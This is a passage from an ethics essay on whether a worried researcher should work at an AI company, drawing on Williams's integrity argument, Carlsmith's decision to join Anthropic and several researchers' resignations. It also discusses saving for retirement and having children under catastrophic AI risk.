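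Some people would refuse a one in two million chance however large the prize. Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows this, but the result depends on what Ruth is cautious about. If she squares the probability that she personally makes a difference, the value of her work falls from 4,000 lives to 0.002, and she should go on teaching. If she squares humanity's chance of survival, which she would raise from 80% to 80.00005%, her work is worth 6,400 lives. The first kind of caution makes sense for someone who wants her own life to have achieved something, and the second for someone who wants humanity to survive and doesn't mind who saves it.

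### Would someone less careful take the job?

Bernard Williams, an English philosopher, described a chemist called George in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George needs work, his health is poor, and his wife's job is straining their young family. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man without these scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

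If only results matter, George should accept the job, since his family will have an income and the research will go more slowly. Williams thought this answer ignored our special responsibility for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do if we don't stop them. Opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments George has built his life around. Williams argued that asking him to set it aside because of what a rival applicant would do is an attack on his integrity, meaning the connection between his actions and his deepest convictions.

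A critic can reply that George would be putting his integrity ahead of the lives of anyone the other man's weapons kill. Williams didn't think integrity always comes first. In a companion example, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting another himself, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it. But Williams denied that adding up the results could settle such questions on its own.

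The replacement argument works differently for different AI jobs. If an equally good applicant would otherwise take the job, Ruth does little extra harm by making models more capable, but also little extra good by working on safety. To do much good in a safety job, she therefore needs some reason to think that the next candidate would be worse. Carlsmith gives such a reason when he says that his background especially suits him to his new role. A safety researcher also wants her work to succeed, whereas George would be useful to the world mainly by being less zealous than the other man.

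Whole companies use the same argument. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, and Khaleej Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026) quotes him on his former colleagues: "They believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". If every company believes this of its rivals, together they create the race each fears. Carlsmith thinks the prospect of someone else building superintelligence is the only viable justification for trying to build it now, but he warns that people can misuse this justification when they just want to be involved.

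Carlsmith also considers the reply that a company should follow whatever policy it wants all companies to follow, and so should stop. He rejects it because some developers plan to go ahead whatever anyone else does, and one company's restraint wouldn't influence them. This is a reason against stopping alone, but it doesn't justify opposing a halt that would bind everyone, and he thinks Anthropic should be ready to support one.

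### Why did Coxon and Sharma leave?

Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and code, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found its efforts sincere, but came to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the race to force it to do so.

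In International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon says that his first thought was "I can't be part of this anymore." He decided only afterwards that resigning could be useful. His first reason is much like George's, because it concerns what he himself was doing. That reason doesn't depend on whether Anthropic can hire another mathematician, so the replacement argument doesn't refute it.

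His second reason depends on how many people listen, which is hard to predict. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about one million. Lichtenberg suggests that the public was more willing to listen in September because so many people had turned against data centres, and that a claim can also spread just because others are already repeating it. The next researcher who resigns with much the same warning could reach a hundredth of Coxon's audience.

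Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, he wanted work that better reflected his values. He wrote that the world was in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", not only from AI or bioweapons. *AI safety leader says 'world is in peril'* reports that he planned to write, study poetry and move back to Britain to "become invisible". This looks like withdrawal, and a quietist might approve of it, though Sharma needn't share the quietist's bleak view of human life. Since AI was only one of his concerns, he might have left Anthropic even if he had thought AI less dangerous.

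Neither man seems to have published a p(doom). Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but that is a report of other people's beliefs. In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he accepts the label "doomer" if it means someone who thinks we will die unless we change what we are doing. That forecast is conditional, and he also says he is optimistic about the potential for coordination.

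### Can people do more from the inside?

Coxon told NBC that people who try to stay inside the companies end up perpetuating the race, according to Infobae's *Podría pasar el año que viene* (2026). Carlsmith thinks insiders can do things that outsiders can't. A leading AI company can study the most powerful models and publish what it learns, set an example for testing dangerous systems, and give governments credible evidence of danger. He accepts that companies have strong incentives to resist a halt, but thinks some of this work would make a halt more likely. The work would also help during a halt, because researchers would have to use the time to learn how to make AI safe.

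Insiders probably lose their influence when safety becomes very expensive. Carlsmith is wary of plans that rely on Anthropic acting against its commercial interests, especially if the cost would be crippling. A commenter asked whether investors would replace Dario Amodei if he tried to pull Anthropic out of the AI race. The commenter understood that, as of November 2024, a trust set up to protect the company's mission controlled three of the five board seats. Investors couldn't dismiss Amodei directly, but a large enough majority of shareholders might be able to change the trust and then dismiss him.

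Evan Hubinger has stayed at Anthropic, where he leads research on alignment. When Coxon resigned, Hubinger publicly agreed with him that the people building AI really believe it could kill everyone, and put the chance of that at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The public might have dismissed Coxon as a disgruntled former employee if senior people still at the company hadn't backed him. Someone who wants the public to hear the truth about AI companies may therefore want some researchers to leave and others to stay.

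Even if Ruth could do some good at an AI company, she might worry about complicity, which means knowingly contributing to a wrong that other people commit. Many doctors refuse to take part in executions, although a skilled doctor could make the death less painful. Ruth could refuse a safety job for a similar reason. Carlsmith accepts that someone who joins a harmful institution should expect, as a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is doing. He thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He also thinks a person may sometimes work for a harmful institution if their own work there does enough good.

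The kind of work also matters. A pretraining researcher makes models more powerful, and someone who fears those models should want to slow that work down. A safety researcher adds to the danger less directly. Her work may make the company's products easier to sell, and her presence may persuade the public to trust the company more than they should. Carlsmith wrote his essay partly to prevent such excess trust, by stating how far he endorses Anthropic.

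### Pay, colleagues and judgement

People who join an AI company may also come to see the danger differently because of their colleagues and their pay. Carlsmith notes that the company could be an echo chamber, and that an employee who owns shares in it loses money if safety measures hurt its business. He plans to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave or to see the shares lose their value. One reader asked why he would take shares at all, when his work might lead him to conclude that training or releasing a model was unsafe.

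He also negotiated what he may publish. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI risk, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He says that if he finds he can't write as he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. This is a sensible precaution, but it works only against pressure that he notices. If his opinions slowly drift towards those of his colleagues, he won't feel silenced.

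Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there would have vested. That is good evidence of sincerity, because he gave up money to say something that could harm the company. His warning could also reduce the value of the OpenAI shares he still owns. But sincere people can be wrong, and outsiders have incentives too. A campaigner may depend on donors who expect alarming messages, or lose friends by deciding that the danger is smaller than she thought. Ruth can't escape such pressure by choosing the right employer, but she can write down beforehand what would change her mind and show it to somebody who disagrees with her.

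### Opposing the companies from outside

Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal signed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, a demand that AI companies would find hard to make of themselves. Campaigners can ask governments for laws without worrying about an employer's share price, but they have to rely on others for evidence from inside the companies. Some jobs fall between campaigning and working for an AI company. In August 2026, for example, Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

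| Person | Choice | Main reason given | Stated p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Joined Anthropic | It might be the best way for him to help | 10% or more |
| Sharma | Left Anthropic to write and study poetry | He wanted work that better reflected his values | None found |
| Coxon | Left Anthropic and called for coordination | He couldn't be part of the race any more | None found |
| Bengio | Campaigns from outside | Nobody should build superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support | About 20% |

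Carlsmith and Coxon are the most useful pair to compare because they agree about so much. Both think Anthropic's concern about safety is sincere, both object to a private company taking this risk on everyone's behalf, and both want developers to hold back together. They disagree about whether an insider helps to change the race or only contributes to it. They also had different jobs, so someone could consistently advise Coxon to stop making models more powerful and Carlsmith to keep working on the models' values.

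The right choice also depends on what others have already chosen. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic may be attracting too many of the people who worry most about AI, which leaves fewer for governments, universities and other companies. If nearly all of them worked at Anthropic, the next one might do more good almost anywhere else, but a single cautious researcher could be very valuable there if nearly all the others had left. So Ruth can admire Carlsmith's decision without thinking she should follow him.

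### Saving for retirement and having children

People who expect a catastrophe also have to decide whether to make long-term personal plans. Nate Soares of MIRI told The Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't save for retirement because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave the magazine a different reason. He expects everything to be automated by the time he could draw a pension, if people are still alive.

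A 20% risk of an AI catastrophe wouldn't justify giving up saving for retirement. Suppose a 30-year-old saves $1,000 and earns 5% a year after inflation, which grows to about $5,500 by the time she is 65. A one in five chance that nobody will be alive to spend it lowers the average to about $4,400, as if she had earned 4.3% a year. At a 90% risk, the average is only $550, and she might prefer to spend the $1,000 now. But if she would otherwise be destitute in old age, she should probably still save something, because saving is worthwhile if a dollar would be worth at least about 1.8 times as much to her then as it is today. Automation makes the choice less clear, because it could make savings unnecessary or leave people with nothing else to live on.

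In *Raising Children on the Eve of AI* (2024), Julia Wise, a writer in the effective altruism movement, says she mostly imagines her children in fairly normal futures, with college and jobs. She finds it harder to imagine the other possibilities, which include AI killing a lot of people. A parent who puts the risk at 20% by 2100 isn't necessarily fooling herself when she plans for the normal future, because her estimate leaves an 80% chance that AI won't kill a baby born today before the age of about 74.

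Couples who put the risk much higher can still decide to have a child if they think a short, happy life is worth having. For most of history, roughly half of all children died before they grew up, though their parents had far less choice about having them. Someone who accepts Benatar's asymmetry would decide against having a child even if AI posed no risk.
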